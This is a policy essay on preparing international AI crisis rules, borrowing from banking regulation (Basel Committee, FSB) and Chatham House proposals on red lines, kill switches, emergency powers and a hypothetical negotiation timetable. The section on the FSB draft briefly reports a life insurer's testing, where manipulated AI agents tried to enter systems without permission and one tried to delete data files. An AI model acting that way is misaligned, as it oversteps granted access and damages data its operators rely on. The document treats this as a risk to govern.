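Negotiators could borrow definitions from the EU's AI Act and the Hiroshima reporting framework, but they still need a common draft of what developers would have to do in an emergency. Chatham House suggests the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance as a place for informal talks, where officials could explore ideas without committing their governments.

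Such a draft could include red lines, meaning types or levels of AI risk that governments agree in advance not to accept. Crossing one would trigger a procedure. If a model helped someone design a biological weapon, for example, the developer might have to report the incident. According to Chatham House, experts from different countries agree to some extent that red lines matter, but governments would still have to decide where to draw each line and how to tell whether a model has crossed it.

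Banks disagreed widely about the capital they needed for identical portfolios. AI developers that test their own models could disagree just as widely about whether a model has crossed a red line, so the draft needs to specify the test as well as the line.

### Crisis mandates and triggers

Chatham House wants the AI safety and security institutes to have a formal role in a crisis. Some already have agreements with leading developers and test models together. But before an institute could order a company to act, its government would have to give it the power and money to do so and decide which other agencies it could overrule. Bank supervisors already had such powers in 2008, so the Basel Committee could concentrate on the content of the rules.

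The paper proposes that cross-border preparation start with rapid-response teams from allied countries. The Financial Stability Forum is a partial precedent because it also started small. But its members already included the countries at the centre of the financial crisis, whereas a team of American allies would leave out China.

Governments could also pass laws granting emergency powers that take effect automatically when a defined condition occurs. Officials could then demand data from a company, temporarily restrict a system and alert their foreign counterparts. Chatham House wants courts to be able to limit these powers and wants strict transparency about their use.

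The capital conservation buffer works in a similar way, automatically limiting a bank's payouts when its capital falls too low. But banks kept their capital well above that level in 2020, and an AI trigger could also change behaviour before anyone reaches it. If a high score on a dangerous-capability test set off restrictions, a developer would have a reason to test less thoroughly. A trigger such as a confirmed break-in at another organisation would be harder to avoid.

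Emergency powers are of little use if the developer cannot carry out the order. The paper recommends building "circuit breakers" and "kill switches" into AI systems. A circuit breaker stops certain outputs, such as the solution to a problem that was preventing someone from carrying out a chemical attack. A kill switch pauses or shuts down the whole system. Neither would do much about a model that thousands of people have already downloaded and can run on their own computers.

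### Contacts and information

Central bankers had been meeting in Basel for decades before 2008, so they knew whom to call. Chatham House proposes emergency lines between governments for AI incidents, modelled on the Cold War hotline, and regular contact between technical experts. During the WannaCry attack, experts in different countries worked together outside ordinary diplomacy. The international network of AI institutes offers similar contact between experts, though they cannot make commitments on behalf of their governments.

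Chatham House wants AI companies to set up emergency channels with governments, and to include in them the energy and telecommunications firms that a failure could also affect. Some of the necessary duties already exist. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) notes that some jurisdictions require developers to tell business users about a system's limits and security, and that some AI suppliers must report incidents. But a duty to report incidents at home does not guarantee that a foreign government will learn of them in time, as Australia found after the Medicare breach.

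The closest financial precedent for contacts between AI regulators is the colleges of supervisors, which were still incomplete a year after the Financial Stability Forum asked for them. That delay is a good reason to arrange the contacts before anyone needs them.

Governments and companies can also practise for failures together. In Britain, a group of public and private organisations maintains a library of scenarios for testing how well financial firms would cope with disruption. The 2026 edition includes a scenario in which an attacker uses AI agents to get past a firm's controls, create staff accounts and commit large-scale fraud. Such an exercise can reveal, for example, that nobody knows who is allowed to shut down a system, and it can be run without agreement on a new rule.

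### The FSB's draft for financial firms

Finance already has a prepared text on AI. On 10 June 2026 the FSB published a draft of twelve practices for financial firms and allowed 42 days for comments. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the final version followed on 15 October, 127 days after the draft. Stressed VaR took longer, 178 days from proposal to final standard, at the height of a crisis. But the AI practices are voluntary and include nothing comparable to a capital charge, so the FSB's members had much less to disagree about.

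The first four practices cover how a firm's leaders oversee AI. The next six cover particular uses, including data, testing and human supervision, and the last two cover cyber security and outside suppliers. The practices also deal directly with a firm's own AI agents, and the FSB recommends giving each agent only the access it needs. This would limit the damage from problems like those a life insurer in one case study found during testing. People could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files.

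The practices reach developers mainly through their customers. For example, a bank that wants to use an outside company's model to assess loan applications should investigate the company, ask how the model works and where it fails, and write audit and termination rights into the contract. If the developer will not provide enough information, the bank can test the model more, have staff check its decisions or restrict it to less important tasks. If those controls are not enough, it can reject the model. The bank should also know how to continue with another supplier, or by hand, if the service stops.

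This approach follows from the FSB's membership, since financial regulators supervise banks and generally have no power over developers. A bank can ask for better terms, but a developer with plenty of other customers may refuse. The bank is still accountable for decisions made with a system it cannot inspect. In *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, Freas, Werry and Simon expect many firms to face this problem.

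The practices would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, since neither company involved was a financial firm. The FSB (2026) said when it published the draft that the practices were "not developed to address recent risks" from frontier models, although some would help firms respond.

The text binds nobody, but Freas and colleagues think it will influence supervisors, and it could still be useful after a failure. If an AI supplier's breakdown stopped payments at several banks, supervisors could make the text's advice on backup plans compulsory. They would need to add a deadline and a list of the services covered, and they would have to look elsewhere for rules for the supplier itself.

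### An AI body modelled on finance

In *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), a Foreign Affairs essay, political scientist Ian Bremmer and DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman proposed a "Geotechnology Stability Board" modeled partly on the FSB. Under their plan, national regulators and international standard-setters would work together to prevent and contain AI crises, with technology companies also involved.

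An AI board modeled on the FSB could start quickly because, like the FSB, it wouldn't need a treaty. But it would have few standard-setters or national agencies to coordinate, so it might diagnose a problem well and have no organization to send its findings to. A body modeled on the Basel Committee could write the standards itself, but its members would still need agencies with power over developers to apply them.

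Critics can also point to the FSB's own record. Helleiner called it remarkably toothless, and after years of late adoption, Bailey announced in October 2025 that the FSB would shift its focus from writing policy to monitoring and helping with implementation. An AI body with the same informal powers would probably have the same trouble getting rules applied. The White House's opposition to new oversight bodies makes even a body this weak hard to create before a disaster.

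Chatham House mentions calls for a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, but thinks the best starting point for now is to give the existing network of institutes a larger role. That would be closer to how the Forum became the FSB than to building a new organisation. Chatham House also suggests that the FSB could extend its own crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI, which would not require a new body.

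### An invented timetable

The table below illustrates how much time having a draft and a venue ready might save. It is not a forecast. The case with both ready follows the timeline of the 2009 market-risk revisions. In the other case, governments take seven months to set up a body, as they did with the FSB, and then negotiate at the speed of Basel III. The application dates follow the experience of the EU, which applied both sets of rules a year late.

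| Stage | Draft and venue ready | Neither ready |
|---|---|---|
| AI failure | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Negotiating body exists | Day 0 | Month 7 |
| Agreement on the main terms | Month 10 | Month 31 |
| Final text | Month 10 | Month 34 |
| Planned application | Month 28 | Month 58 |
| Application after a year's delay | Month 40 | Month 70 |

Having a venue and a draft ready in advance saves two and a half years, seven months from the venue and the rest from the draft. This estimate probably overstates the value of the draft, because Basel III was a much larger reform than the 2009 revisions. But seven months is optimistic for a body that governments have to build from nothing, since the Financial Stability Board grew out of the existing Financial Stability Forum.

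AI developers might also comply faster than banks. If they needed only three months after the final text, the rule would apply in month 13 with preparation and month 37 without it. These dates assume that each country already has an agency that can enforce the rule.

Models change much faster than either timetable. Anthropic unveiled Mythos in April 2026 (Euronews, *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns*, 2026). By November, when the company published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, it had released two newer versions, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2. At two versions every seven months, Anthropic alone would release about 11 more by month 40 and 20 by month 70.

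Suppose the model that caused the failure scored 60% on a test of breaking into computers, and governments agreed on strict controls for any model scoring 60% or more. By month 40, cheap models from many companies might score that high. Officials would then have to apply emergency controls to ordinary products or negotiate a new threshold. The test might also be too easy by then to tell dangerous models from the rest.

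A duty to report break-ins, keep records or be able to shut down a system would stay useful longer than a rule tied to a particular score. Capital requirements have lasted for a similar reason. The 8% minimum has stayed in place since 1988, while the Basel Committee has repeatedly changed the definition of capital and how banks measure their risks.

### When a prepared draft could do harm

A draft written in advance may address the wrong failure. The Basel Committee's planned charge for defaults would have missed most of the trading losses of 2007–08, but the Committee could widen it because the cause of those losses was close to the one it had expected. A draft treaty on AI and biological weapons would help negotiators much less if AI caused a breakdown in the payment system. Dividing a draft into separate modules reduces this risk if at least one of them fits the failure that occurs.

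The people who write a draft can also favour themselves. Lall found that large banks gained from reaching the regulators early, and AI developers would have a similar advantage because they know the most about the systems. The FSB (2026) published the responses to its June draft. Respondents included banking and insurance associations from the United States, Germany and Spain, as well as AI organisations that do not represent banks. RGP's *Response to Consultation* criticised the draft for supporting the benefits of AI with detailed case studies but describing the risks mostly in general bullet points.

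Wilkinson and colleagues argue that governments should prepare so they can influence decisions early, because those with no proposals may be "locked out" after a crisis. This is a fair point, but governments that are absent while others write the draft may be locked out too. Publishing drafts and inviting comments, as the FSB did, would at least let outsiders object before an emergency leaves no time to do so.

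Officials may also use a prepared text for something unrelated, as G20 leaders did when they added measures against tax secrecy to a plan for repairing the banks. Emergency AI powers would be more dangerous, because a government that could shut down a model after a security alert might use the power against a foreign competitor or a service its critics relied on. The conditions for using the power therefore need to be narrow enough for a court to check whether they have been met.

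Scheduled review would help most with outdated drafts. A text that nobody yet has to follow is easy to revise, and officials could do it every year or after each serious incident. The FSB plans to keep updating its AI practices as the technology changes, according to DIGIT. Review would do less about industry influence, because the best-informed companies would take part in every revision. It would do nothing about an emergency power that a government had already misused. Such a power should expire unless someone renews it, just as the American leverage-ratio exemption for bank holding companies expired in March 2021.

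An AI rule would need its first review early. Governments often count the years to a review from the day a rule takes effect. With a three-year wait, the first review would not come until month 76 even on the prepared timetable, more than six years after the failure. If the three years ran from the date of the final text instead, the review would come in month 46, six months after developers had to start complying.
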